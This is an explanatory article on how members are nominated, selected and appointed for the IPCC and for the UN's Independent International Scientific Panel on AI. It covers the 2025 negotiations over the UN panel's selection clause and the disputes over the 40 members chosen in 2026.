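# How experts are chosen for international AI science panels

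## The stages of choosing experts, and how the IPCC handles them

An international science panel is a group of experts who read the published research on a question and report to governments what it establishes and where it remains uncertain. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988 and which now has 195 member states. AI has two counterparts: the United Nations' 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. People dispute who sits on such bodies because assessments depend largely on judgment. The authors decide which studies deserve weight and which minority views deserve a mention, and a minister who cannot read thousands of papers has to trust them. Governments therefore care who the authors are, as do scientists, though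 often for different reasons.

The usual research account of why some assessments influence policy comes from David Cash and colleagues, writing in 2002. *From regional climate models to usable information* summarises their account: scientific information must be salient (relevant to a decision someone faces), credible (up to the technical standards of the field) and legitimate (produced by a fair process that considered different parties' interests). A panel's membership mostly affects its credibility and legitimacy. A panel has scientific credibility when researchers accept that it is competent and that its findings follow from the evidence. It has legitimacy when governments accept that its composition is fair and that it has the standing to inform them. A panel of eminent researchers from four rich countries might satisfy most of their colleagues but still have little legitimacy with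 the governments of Kenya or Indonesia.

Politicization means choosing members, or shaping findings, to serve political interests instead of scientific merit. Independence is the members' freedom from control by governments, companies or the organisation that houses the panel. The choice of members can be politicized even when the members are independent. For example, a government that puts forward only people whose views it already likes has politicized the choice, even if it has no further contact with them and they serve in a personal capacity, representing no one but themselves.

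People arguing over whether governments should "choose" the experts often conflate several decisions. Nomination proposes a person but does not give them a seat. Selection determines which nominees go on the final list, and appointment formally gives them their seats. Conditions such as regional quotas or a duty to disclose financial interests limit whoever is deciding at each stage. How much power a stage carries depends on the rules for the others. If only governments may nominate, each can veto its own scientists, since nobody can select a person who wasn't nominated. If others may nominate too, that veto becomes more like a recommendation.

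### Who elects the selectors

Governments elect the members of the Bureau, the IPCC's scientific leadership, who pick the report authors. Governments do not vote on the authors themselves. Under the election rules, last amended in Geneva (IPCC, 2022), only a member government may nominate a candidate. Each national delegation casts one secret vote, and a simple majority wins. Of the 34 seats, Europe has eight, Africa seven and Asia six, while South America, the South-West Pacific, and North and Central America with the Caribbean have four each. The Chair's seat counts towards no region. Once a region has filled its quota, its remaining candidates drop out of later ballots. Each of the three working groups (on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions) has two co-chairs, one of them from a developing country. Every candidate must file a curriculum vitae and a conflict-of-interest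 disclosure form.

For the Bureau, then, governments control every stage, within quotas that they wrote themselves. Their control over authors is much looser.

### From nomination to the author list

For its Seventh Assessment Report, the IPCC (2025) accepted author nominations from national focal points (the government offices that deal with the IPCC), accredited observer organisations such as universities and scientific networks, and members of the Bureau. Individuals cannot apply directly and have to persuade one of these to nominate them.

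Focal points use that right in different ways. Britain's is in the energy ministry, and the UK government's *IPCC Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2025) invited any interested expert to send a form and a short CV by 10 April. According to the UK government's *Contributing to the IPCC* (2025), the focal point nominates applicants who meet the criteria, and the Bureau then decides. Britain therefore uses an open call, a public invitation to any qualified person, to find candidates for government nomination, although the two methods are often treated as rivals. The IPCC's rules do not require other countries to do the same.

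Selection belongs to the bureau of each working group. The procedures that the IPCC (2011) adopted in Kampala tell it to choose from the lists, but also to consider "other experts as appropriate, known through their publications and works". A bureau may thus go past every nominator. The composition of each author team is to reflect four criteria:

- the range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views and expertise;
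- geographical representation, with at least one and normally two or more authors from developing countries;
- a mixture of people with and without previous IPCC experience;
- gender balance.

The procedures do not assign weights to these aims. The bureau judges how much expertise to give up for geographical balance, subject to "general guidance and review" by governments and a later report on how far it met the aims.

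Working Group III, which covers emissions cuts, described to governments how it chose its experts in the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2025). Nominations closed on 17 April 2025. Within four days, the group's support staff had compiled the names and matched them to keywords for expertise. Bureau members then spent nearly six weeks ranking nominees independently, each trying to identify one coordinating lead author, four lead authors and one review editor for every chapter. Coordinating lead authors run a chapter, lead authors write its sections, and review editors check that the writers deal properly with comments. The Bureau members compared their rankings in online meetings in June and settled the teams for 15 chapters over three days in Geneva.

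There was no separate vote to appoint the authors. The three bureaux presented their lists on 2 July, and on 15 August the Secretary of the IPCC (2025) sent governments the names. By then the nominations of all appointed authors had gone through a conflict-of-interest review. In practice, the scientists on the bureaux select and appoint authors in a single step, and governments keep indirect influence by electing those scientists.

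### What the figures for the Seventh Assessment Report show

The IPCC (2025) announced 664 authors and review editors, about 18% of the 3,771 nominees. They come from 111 countries, and 51% are from developing countries and economies in transition, up from 44% in the previous cycle. Women make up 46%, up from 33%.

The global south's share of IPCC authors depends on whether they are counted by workplace or citizenship. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, an analysis by the climate news site Carbon Brief published by Eco-Business, found that the authors work in 90 countries, with 42% of authors at institutions in the global south. Half are citizens of southern countries, which is roughly 50 more authors than work there. IPCC scientists had earlier told Carbon Brief that southern experts often find it easier to apply through northern institutions.

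The totals do not show whether nomination or selection contributed more to this balance, but Working Group III published enough detail to determine this for its own authors. The rates in the last column are calculated from the IPCC's counts.

| Working Group III | Nominees | Selected | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,211 | 222 | 18.3% |
| Developing countries and economies in transition | 590 | 113 | 19.2% |
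| Other countries | 621 | 109 | 17.6% |
| Women | 452 | 92 | 20.4% |
| All other nominees | 759 | 130 | 17.1% |
| New to the IPCC | 682 | 133 | 19.5% |
| With IPCC experience | 529 | 89 | 16.8% |

The bureau slightly favoured women, newcomers and people from developing countries. Women made up 41% of the teams, compared with about 37% if the bureau had chosen at random from the nominees. For people from developing countries, the share was 51% rather than 49%. Those who decided which names to send had mostly settled the panel's composition on these traits before the bureau began its work. The table does not cover scientific quality or opinions, where selection may have mattered far more.

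### The case for government nomination

There are three arguments for starting with government nominations. The first is that a government that has nominated people and followed the work from the start should find it harder to dismiss the result. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* gives this as the reason for involving governments in the IPCC's process at all. The second is that in a country with few internationally known researchers, a ministry may know who is competent when a search committee in Geneva or New York does not. The third, which advocates mention less, is that a government's nomination usually comes with travel funding, because the IPCC (2025) expects whoever nominates an expert to pay for that expert's travel.

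IPBES, the IPCC's biodiversity counterpart, favours government nominees through a cap that the IPCC does not have. Organisations other than governments, which IPBES calls "relevant stakeholders", can also nominate experts, but their nominees should not exceed 20% of the people selected. A scientific committee, the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, makes the selection within that cap. A later IPBES guide describes the rule as a split, with 80% for government nominees and 20% for organisations' nominees, but the original wording sets only a maximum, so the committee could select no stakeholder nominees and still comply. The cap does not cover contributing authors, whom the selected experts recruit themselves for particular passages (IPBES, 2025).

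The most serious challenge to the reach argument comes from the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments*. The council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC in 2010 at the request of the UN and the IPCC itself, after errors were found in the Fourth Assessment Report, including a false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers. Its committee interviewed participants and circulated a questionnaire, and more than 400 people contributed. Some scientists complained that nobody had nominated them despite their qualifications. This frustration was strongest in developing countries, where government nomination is supposed to help. Scientists there felt that focal points sometimes passed over the best volunteers, either because they didn't know who those people were or because "political considerations are given more weight than scientific qualifications". The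 committee concluded that these countries might have more expertise than their pool of nominees suggested.

This testimony shows that a good number of participants believed politics had influenced nominations, but not how often they were right. People with a grievance are more likely to answer a questionnaire, and the committee did not publish a count of the focal points who behaved this way or compare nominees with the researchers they had displaced.

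The InterAcademy Council also criticized how the IPCC selected authors. In 2010 the IPCC had no formal selection criteria, although some co-chairs had devised their own. Most respondents approved of the teams, but few knew why some people were chosen over others, and many found the choices arbitrary. The committee warned that this lack of transparency could raise suspicions of bias, and it recommended formal criteria and a formal process. It also found that, because of geographical balance, teams for the regional chapters often missed leading experts who lived elsewhere. Five of seven such chapters had at most one contributing author from outside the region. By November 2011 the IPCC procedures contained the four criteria and an instruction to engage experts from outside a region where their contribution is essential.

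The 111 countries suggest that reach has improved since, but it is hard to say who deserves the credit. Before the 2025 deadline, the bureau of Working Group III supported more than a dozen webinars for particular regions and groups, from Central Africa to the Pacific islands, to tell researchers how to get nominated. Here the selectors were doing outreach that focal points might not do. In the same month, the InterAcademy Partnership (2025) advised applicants on what to do if a focal point never replied. The published totals do not divide nominees by route, so they cannot show whether ministries found people whom other nominators would have missed. The research network Future Earth, an observer organisation, nominated 27 people, and five (19%) were selected, almost exactly the general rate. This is only one network, but its result gives no sign that the Bureau treats nominees from observer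 organisations less favourably.

Government nomination can also bring in people whose independence others will question. Carbon Brief's count in Eco-Business includes 13 authors at institutions in Saudi Arabia, only five of whom are Saudi citizens. One of the 13 is an employee of the state oil company, Saudi Aramco. An oil company's engineer may know a great deal about carbon capture, and all the authors passed the conflict-of-interest review, but that may not convince outside researchers that they are independent.

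### When a government stops nominating

In 2025 the United States government stopped nominating experts to the IPCC. Until then it had invited applications through a public notice, nominated the people it preferred and helped pay for their travel. In March 2025, with the IPCC's call open, Inside Climate News' *Some US Scientists Stick with the IPCC* (2025) reported that researchers no longer expected such a notice. The State Department had nominated experts under every earlier administration, according to AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* (2026), but it has nominated nobody since February 2025.

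Ten universities and research institutions with observer status took over nominating US scientists. They formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, hosted by the American Geophysical Union (AGU). Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* reported that the alliance asked researchers to nominate themselves. This was close to a national open call, but without government backing. In April the alliance sent the IPCC 284 names, or 282 by another of AGU's counts.

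The number of American authors fell, but sources differ on how much. Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* gives a figure of 46 from the IPCC's records, compared with 210 for the Fifth Assessment Report a decade earlier. Carbon Brief counted 55 people working in the United States, compared with 74 for the Sixth Assessment Report. The figures of 46 and 55 probably differ because the first is based on citizenship and the second on workplace. Pamela McElwee of Rutgers University, who chairs the alliance, told Inside Climate News that the American total was as high as in the previous cycle. That is inconsistent with Carbon Brief's figures, unless she and Carbon Brief were counting different things.

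One explanation for the fall is the US government's withdrawal. Carbon Brief's count, published in Eco-Business, shows that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a federal agency whose scientists were ordered to stop IPCC work, went from eight authors to one. Those seven authors are part of the 19 US places lost between the two cycles. McElwee said that lack of federal support could not explain the whole drop, and that fewer Americans had "made space for other folks". The longer series supports her account. Most of the decline from 210 came before 2025, while the US government was still nominating experts, and the share of authors from developing countries has been rising. The teams have also shrunk, from 721 people to 664, which would have reduced the US total by about six even if its share had not changed.

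Each explanation probably accounts for part of the fall, but the figures cannot show exactly how much, because no count of American nominees in earlier cycles is available. If all 55 came through the alliance, about 19% of its nominees were chosen, and if some came by other routes, the share was lower. American nominees therefore seem to have been chosen at about the same rate as other nominees. There is no sign that the Bureau punished them for their government's absence or made special efforts to keep them.

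So a government's refusal to nominate did not shut its scientists out, because there were parallel nomination routes. The outcome could have been different under the IPBES cap of 20% on nominees of non-government organisations. Applied to the IPCC's 664 places, that cap would leave about 133 for all such nominees, and 55 Americans would fill over 40% of them.

The alliance could not replace the government as an employer. NASA kept its chief scientist, Katherine Calvin, from attending the IPCC's plenary in China in February 2025 and then dismissed her. She remained the elected co-chair of Working Group III. "We see no route to her leaving that role," the IPCC's Chair, Jim Skea, told Inside Climate News. Her election protected her position in the IPCC but not her salary. The United States had nominated experts for decades, yet in January 2026 the administration announced that it would leave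 the IPCC. One withdrawal does not refute the ownership argument that nominating experts creates some attachment to the institution, but it suggests that the attachment may be weak.

### Approval of the summary

Apart from any role in choosing authors, governments influence IPCC reports by approving the Summary for Policymakers, which opens each report and is the part ministers are most likely to read. Under the IPCC procedures, government delegates approve the summary through "detailed, line by line discussion and agreement". They only accept the underlying chapters, which means that governments consider them comprehensive and balanced but have not negotiated the text. The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters' content.

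The approval session in September 2013 is an example. One chapter had concluded that warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, which implies a fixed "carbon budget". *Changing climate change* says that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions in the summary, and that this passage was reportedly the last that delegates approved. The finding was already in the chapter, so the dispute was about what governments would endorse.

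Respondents to the InterAcademy Council raised more concerns about line-by-line approval than about any other part of the process. Most accepted that it gave governments a stake in the conclusions, but many suspected political motives behind late changes of wording. The committee noted some restraints on political influence, since rival agendas may cancel out and the scientists in the room can reject an amendment that contradicts the underlying report. It also noted that sessions often run all night, which favours large delegations and people with stamina, and that authors may have to contradict their own government's delegates. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* treats this final stage as the exception in a process that scientists otherwise run independently.

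A panel could keep government nomination and drop line-by-line approval, or the reverse, and an argument against one is not necessarily an argument against the other. In 2025 the United States had dozens of authors but sent no delegation to either of the IPCC's plenary sessions. A country with no authors can still delay approval of a sentence in the summary, as well as other plenary decisions. AGU reported that in October 2026 Skea suspended the plenary in Addis Ababa because governments could not agree on the timetable for the Seventh Assessment Report or on the budget for 2027.

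## How governments settled the UN Panel's selection rule in 2025

In September 2024, UN member states agreed to create a scientific panel on AI but left the method of choosing its members for later talks. One model was the IPCC, where governments elect the scientists who pick the authors. The UN had also just tried another method, in which the Secretary-General picked the experts and governments had no vote.

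### The Advisory Body of 2023

The Secretary-General used that method for the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary group that spent a year drafting recommendations on how the world should govern AI. The Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, issued a public call for nominations, reproduced in the United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone could nominate themselves or another expert until 31 August 2023. Serving officials and people from companies, universities and civil society were all eligible. The Secretariat wanted a balance of regions, genders, ages and disciplines, but the only criterion it published for individual nominees was "suitability, capacity and willingness to contribute".

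The United Nations planned for up to 32 members on its advisory body, according to its *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, but the body ended up with 39, from 33 countries. It began work on 26 October, eight weeks after nominations closed. The United Nations received more than 2,000 nominations, according to its *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, so fewer than 2% succeeded, compared with about 18% for the IPCC's current report. Since a nomination gave someone so little chance of a seat, the people who sorted the names had nearly all the power over who was chosen.

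Some members of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI had close ties to government or industry. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists as co-chairs James Manyika, a senior vice president of Google-Alphabet, and Carme Artigas, formerly Spain's secretary of state for AI. The United Arab Emirates' minister of state for AI was also a member. All three served in a personal capacity. This mix is easier to defend on a body that recommends policy than on one meant to assess evidence, including evidence about Google's products.

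Civil society groups objected to the procedure in Global Partners Digital's *Letter re High Level Advisory Board on AI* (2023), which lists 28 organisations. They complained that three weeks was too short for them to agree on joint nominees and that nobody outside the UN knew what "suitability" meant. They asked the Secretariat for six more weeks, for its criteria, and for the nominees' names once the call had closed.

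### What developing countries asked for

The talks on the new panel began in January 2025 under two co-facilitators, the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain. The largest bloc was the Group of 77 and China, which negotiates for 134 developing countries. In February the Group of 77 (2025) asked for a structure "akin to the IPCC". Governments would sit in a plenary and elect a bureau, with seats spread fairly across regions. Scientists would join the working groups through a nomination and review process like the IPCC's. In March the Group of 77 said the panel had to balance "political legitimacy and scientific credibility". It said this required separate and clearly defined roles for states and scientists. The bloc wanted scientists to be selected on merit, rather than hand-picked by ministries, under a leadership that states had elected.

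Citizen Digital's *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance* describes Tony Oweke, a Kenyan diplomat, as the bloc's lead negotiator. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written after the talks, Oweke says developing countries wanted a bigger part in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration. The Global North, he writes, "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". He presents the disagreement as a trade-off between credibility with scientists and relevance to policymakers.

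Oweke represented one side, so his word "fervently" may not be impartial. But his account fits the final resolution, which contains neither the government plenary nor the state-elected bureau that his bloc had proposed. He also reports that governments largely agreed on protecting the panel from large technology companies, which fund much of AI research, and from the UN's own agencies, which compete with one another for mandates and donors' money.

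### The clause in seven versions

Between February and August 2025 the selection clause went through at least seven published versions. "Rev" is the UN's label for a revised draft.

| Version | Who selects | Who appoints | Standing of governments' nominations | Caps and disclosure of interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee | Not stated | None | None |
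| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General (20 experts); General Assembly (40 advisers) | The same | One of three sources of nominees for the expert seats | Disclosure compulsory; advisers' seats split equally among regions |
| Rev 1, 15 May | A committee of 20 | The same committee | States nominate and elect half the committee | None reported |
| Rev 2, 4 June | Secretary-General, after an open call | General Assembly, from a "closed list" | "Due consideration", shared with other nominations | Disclosure encouraged |
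| Rev 3, 24 June | Secretary-General, after an open call | General Assembly, from a list | "Due consideration", shared with other nominations | Disclosure compulsory; two per nationality; no UN employees |
| Rev 4, 17 July | Secretary-General, after an open call | General Assembly, from a list | None | Disclosure compulsory; two per affiliation; no UN employees |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | Secretary-General, after an open call | General Assembly, from a list | "Due consideration", for Member States only | Disclosure compulsory; two per nationality or affiliation; no UN employees |

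The co-facilitators first suggested an "open nomination process overseen by a selection committee" in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). They did not say who would sit on the committee or who would choose it, even though whoever filled the committee would have controlled the panel. Two weeks later the Group of 77 said it "strongly rejects" the idea, arguing that a selection committee was unnecessary if states elected a bureau.

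In the zero draft, the first full text, the co-facilitators divided the panel into two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20 from people nominated by states, "relevant stakeholders" and networks of AI experts, and would also name its two chairs. The General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with eight seats for each of the UN's five regional groups. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary by a civil society project on digital policy, the Expert Committee would define the research areas, assign the members of both committees to working groups and oversee everything the panel published, while the advisers would "contribute". Governments would therefore have voted on two thirds of the members, but only on those with the weaker role.

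### Civil society, industry and the Oxford proposal

People who wanted less government involvement in the panel criticised the zero draft. In April, seven organisations and three individuals signed Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), which asked for safeguards against "corporate capture and/or state dominance". They worried most that the elected committee, because its role was so loosely described, might "mediate or neutralise" the experts' findings. They also argued that experts have little reason to work unpaid for a panel that is not truly independent. They wanted members to keep disclosing their interests after appointment, and the draft included wording to that effect from Rev 2 onwards.

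Industry bodies shared the worry about states but wanted more room for companies. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) argued that many AI breakthroughs come from the private sector and that the panel should benefit from the views of scientists who work there. It welcomed the rule that members serve in a personal capacity, but also asked for "representatives of the private sector". CCIA, a trade association of computer and internet companies, wanted the panel to "include representatives from industry" and asked for protection against "undue political interference". A company's scientist can serve in a personal capacity, but not as a representative of industry, and neither group resolved this conflict in its submission.

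*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, offered the most detailed compromise. It proposed giving each stage of the selection to a different party. Applications would be open. The Secretary-General's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) would publish criteria, screen the applicants and draw up a list of 15 to 20 experts. A council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly for three-year terms, would then approve the list. The paper borrowed this arrangement from civil aviation, where a council of 36 states appoints the technical commission.

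Morse and colleagues would have barred anyone currently working for a government or a company, and anyone earning significant consulting fees from either, but former employees could apply. They reasoned that the people who draft the main report must be credible to scientists, and that governments would be more likely to treat the report as relevant to them if they had approved the list. The ban would exclude industry professionals, who they acknowledged have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks". To recover some of that knowledge, they proposed creating an industry advisory council and letting up to three people with industry ties join each working group. The panel might also lose expertise through the ban on government employees, since read literally it would exclude researchers at national laboratories, who in some countries are among the few people with the relevant training.

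### Half the selectors each

After five readings of the zero draft, the co-facilitators replaced it with a revised draft, Rev 1, on 15 May. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a 20-member Independent Appointment Committee would appoint a single panel of 40 under Rev 1. States would nominate ten of the committee's members and elect them through a new "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the General Assembly. The Secretary-General would appoint the other ten.

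Rev 1 came closer than any other draft to the IPCC's method. Governments would have elected some members of a selection committee but had no vote on the names it chose. Neither the states' ten members nor the Secretary-General's ten would have had a majority, so if each group had voted as a bloc, the two would have had to bargain over the list. That might have produced a panel with twenty names from each side. The committee members might instead have behaved more like the scientists on an IPCC bureau than like delegates. The committee was never tested because the proposal lasted less than three weeks.

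### The Secretary-General's list

On 4 June the co-facilitators issued Rev 2, which they said combined states' edits with their own "bridging proposals". It no longer included the appointment committee or the Plenary on AI. Under the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, the Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend "a closed list of forty members", which the General Assembly would appoint. The draft did not define "closed". The natural reading is that the Assembly could accept or reject the list but not replace individual names. A government that objected to one person would then have had to persuade the Assembly to reject all forty, which would have left the Secretary-General with nearly all the power.

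Rev 2 was also the only full draft that made disclosure of interests voluntary. Its text had the Assembly encourage candidates to disclose, whereas the zero draft had required them to.

Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) had welcomed the appointment committee and called Rev 2 "a clear regression" towards a more state-centric process. It warned against "a purely state-led selection process", but the draft does not seem to describe one. States would have made the appointments, but the Secretary-General would have selected the candidates through an open call, giving "due consideration" to "nominations submitted by Member States and other nominations". The complaint is fairer if it means that outside groups had lost their best chance of a say in selection, since the Secretary-General could have put some of their people on the committee. According to Global Partners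 Digital, the Group of 77 also objected, telling the other delegations that it could not support the draft.

On 24 June the co-facilitators removed the word "closed". Under Rev 3, the Assembly would appoint the members "in a timebound manner", and the text neither allowed nor forbade changes to the list. Disclosure became compulsory again. UN employees could not serve, which fits Oweke's account of governments wanting to keep the agencies at a distance. No more than two members could have the same nationality, so the 40 members would have to come from at least 20 countries. Without this cap, selecting on scientific reputation alone could easily have filled much of the panel with Americans and Chinese.

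On 17 July, Rev 4 of the United Nations' text removed the references to nominations by Member States and by anyone else. Instead, the Secretary-General was to take into account candidates from countries at "varying levels of technological development, including from developing countries". This was a mixed offer for the Group of 77, because the new wording helped a Kenyan candidate, for example, whoever had put her forward, but gave the Kenyan government's own nomination no particular weight.

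The co-facilitators also changed the cap, from two people of one nationality to two of one affiliation. A nationality cap alone would let a single company place a Canadian, an Indian, a Brazilian and a German on the panel. An affiliation cap prevents this but, on its own, would let any number of Americans serve if they came from enough different institutions. Rev 4 did require the criteria for the open call to be published, as civil society had wanted since 2023.

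Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the two co-facilitators, called Rev 4 the "final draft" and placed it under a silence procedure, meaning it would go forward unless a state objected before one o'clock the next afternoon. But the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) has a fifth revision attached, in a file dated 1 August, and the clause changed again before the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August.

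Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General is to recommend 40 people "with due consideration to nominations from Member States". The resolution restores this phrase but not the "other nominations" that appeared alongside it in June. A university or company may still encourage someone to apply through the open call, but the text calls for due consideration only of governments' nominations. The resolution also keeps Rev 4's wording on technological development and applies both caps, allowing no more than two people "of the same nationality or affiliation".

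At the adoption, the Group of 77 joined the consensus and listed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" among the points it had pressed. It got rather little compared with what it had asked for in February: a phrase about nominations, and formal appointment by the Assembly, where its members are a majority. Northern governments avoided a standing government body above the panel, which was their aim if Oweke is right. The Secretary-General gained the power to select the members, which is odd because governments were anxious to insulate the panel from the UN. Each side probably trusted the Secretary-General more than an arrangement the other side might control.

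### What "due consideration" could mean

The resolution leaves open how much weight "due consideration" gives to governments' nominations. The phrase could require the Secretariat only to read them carefully, or to choose a government's nominee when two candidates are equally good. It could even mean that government nominees should fill most of the seats, although that is hard to reconcile with an open call and with selection for "outstanding expertise". Nobody can check compliance from a list of nominators, as they can with IPBES's 20% cap on nominees from outside government. A government whose nominees were all rejected could not prove a breach, and neither could a scientist who lost a seat to a weaker candidate backed by a ministry.

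Publishing the nominations would let outsiders compare the success rates of government nominees and other applicants. The resolution requires the Secretary-General to publish the selection criteria, but not the candidates' names, who nominated them or why the successful ones were chosen. It does not specify who in the UN should judge the applications, or how to weigh expertise against geographical balance. The resolution dropped the zero draft's equal regional shares, so geographical balance beyond the nationality cap is a matter of judgment.

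The rules on conflicts of interest are also incomplete. Candidates must disclose their conflicts when nominated and, if appointed, throughout their term. But the resolution lists no disqualifying conflicts, assigns no one to review the disclosures, and does not require the UN to publish them. UN staff are the only group it excludes by occupation, so a serving minister or a Google vice president could sit on the panel, as both did on the Advisory Body. The Oxford proposal would have excluded both. The resolution also leaves "affiliation" undefined, although many AI researchers hold a university chair and a company post at the same time. The nationality cap is based on citizenship, not workplace, so a Nigerian professor at Stanford counts toward Nigeria's limit of two rather than the United States'.

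The Assembly's role is the least developed part of the selection rule. The co-facilitators deleted the word "closed" in June, and no wording since then has specified whether the Assembly may remove a name, ask for a replacement or vote on candidates one by one. The resolution also does not specify how to fill a seat if a member resigns, or whether members can serve a second three-year term, which the zero draft expressly allowed.

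## How the UN Panel's 40 members were chosen, and the disputes that followed

The UN Secretariat opened its call for candidates on 25 September 2025, a month after the General Assembly adopted the resolution, and closed it on 31 October. The post is unpaid and lasts three years. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required applicants to fill in an online form in English and email a CV of up to three pages. Anyone who skipped either step was ineligible. The call made no exception for government nominees, though a nomination could strengthen an application. The IPCC, by contrast, requires candidates to have a nominator.

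More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. About 1.5% succeeded, compared with about 18% of the IPCC's nominees. The lower rate does not mean that the UN was stricter, because focal points and observer organisations filter the IPCC's candidates before the Bureau sees them, whereas anyone with a CV could apply to the UN. Outsiders also do not know how many of the 2,600 were serious contenders.

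### Who reviewed the applications

Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: ODET, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, António Guterres called this an "independent review". The reviewers may have been independent of governments and companies, but they belonged to the organisation running the selection. They also had their own interests, given the rivalry Oweke describes between UN agencies. Sharing the review among three agencies may have kept any one from filling the panel with people it favoured. The UN has not explained whether each body read every application, how they settled disagreements, or who narrowed the list to 40.

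The UN has published the selection criteria, the totals for applicants and countries, and the 40 names with short biographies. It does not appear to have published scores, a shortlist, a breakdown of the applicants or a list of the people states nominated. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the 40 members were government nominees. They also cannot tell whether the panel's balance came from the pool of applicants or from the reviewers, as they can for the IPCC using Working Group III's figures.

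The UN has decent reasons to keep some of this private. A well-known researcher may not want colleagues to learn that the UN turned her down, and an applicant in an authoritarian country may not want her government to learn that she applied. But a count of applicants and members by region and type of nomination would not expose anyone.

### One vote on forty people

Guterres announced on 4 February 2026 that he had sent the Assembly his list (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). The Assembly voted on it eight days later. It had adopted the resolution without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay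 voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The members' terms run until 11 February 2029.

The United States objected mainly to the panel's existence. Its delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum to which the panel reports, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the news agency AP, the United States also complained that authoritarian regimes might influence such bodies and that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way". Choosing different members could not have resolved the objection to the mandate, but the UN could have addressed the complaint about transparency by publishing more about the selection. Some governments that voted for the list have since asked the UN for similar information.

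Ukraine supported the panel and had joined a European Union statement welcoming it, but it had "serious reservations" about one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Ukraine's delegate said that he had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank, which suggested a conflict of interest. The United Nations' *Panel Members* describes him as chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission and managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, so he runs part of the bank's work rather than the whole bank. The resolution does not bar panel members from holding either role. The war was presumably a major reason for Ukraine's objection, but ties to a state are not unusual on the panel. For example, Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office.

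Mexico's delegate praised the members' "solid balance" and regretted that anyone had requested a vote "on the list as a whole". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, also regretted the vote.

A single vote on the whole list protects individual members. If the Assembly had voted name by name, a majority could have struck off the Israeli, Iranian or Russian member for reasons unrelated to science, and blocs could have traded votes for each other's candidates. Each deletion would also have disturbed the list's balance of regions, disciplines and sexes. But under a single vote, a state cannot vote against one person without also voting against the other 39. Ukraine could vote for a panel that included Neznamov, vote against a panel it otherwise wanted, or abstain and explain why. A government that foresees this problem has a reason to object privately to the Secretary-General before he submits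 the list. It is not publicly known whether any government did so.

The single vote also makes the total of 117 hard to interpret, since a country could vote in favour despite doubts about several members. Another 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote at all. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, a magazine essay, reports that small island states and smaller African countries were disproportionately absent, and suggests that absence often signals "quiet dissatisfaction". That is possible, but small missions often lack the staff to attend every meeting. The Group of 77, to which most of these countries belong, also spoke in favour of the panel.

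### What the nationality cap balances

The panel has 19 women and 21 men, of 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most the cap allows, and the other 34 countries have one each. The balance is different when members are counted by where they work. The table below uses the UN's biographies and, where these give no location, the count by Kherroubi Garcia (2026) in *Tech Futures*. It places Russia in Europe and Türkiye in the Middle East.

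| Region | Members by nationality | Members by workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 3 |
| Asia and the Middle East | 12 | 9 |
| Australia | 1 | 1 |
| Europe | 12 | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 3 |
| North America | 3 | 11 |

Nine members work in the United States, but only two count as American. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal and Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia both teach at Princeton, and Hoda Heidari of Iran teaches at Carnegie Mellon. Five of the eight African members work outside Africa. The cap limited the number of American citizens, as its drafters intended, but it does not affect where members earn their salaries, whose grants they depend on, or which government can put pressure on their employers. The last of these can matter, as NASA's dismissal of an IPCC co-chair showed.

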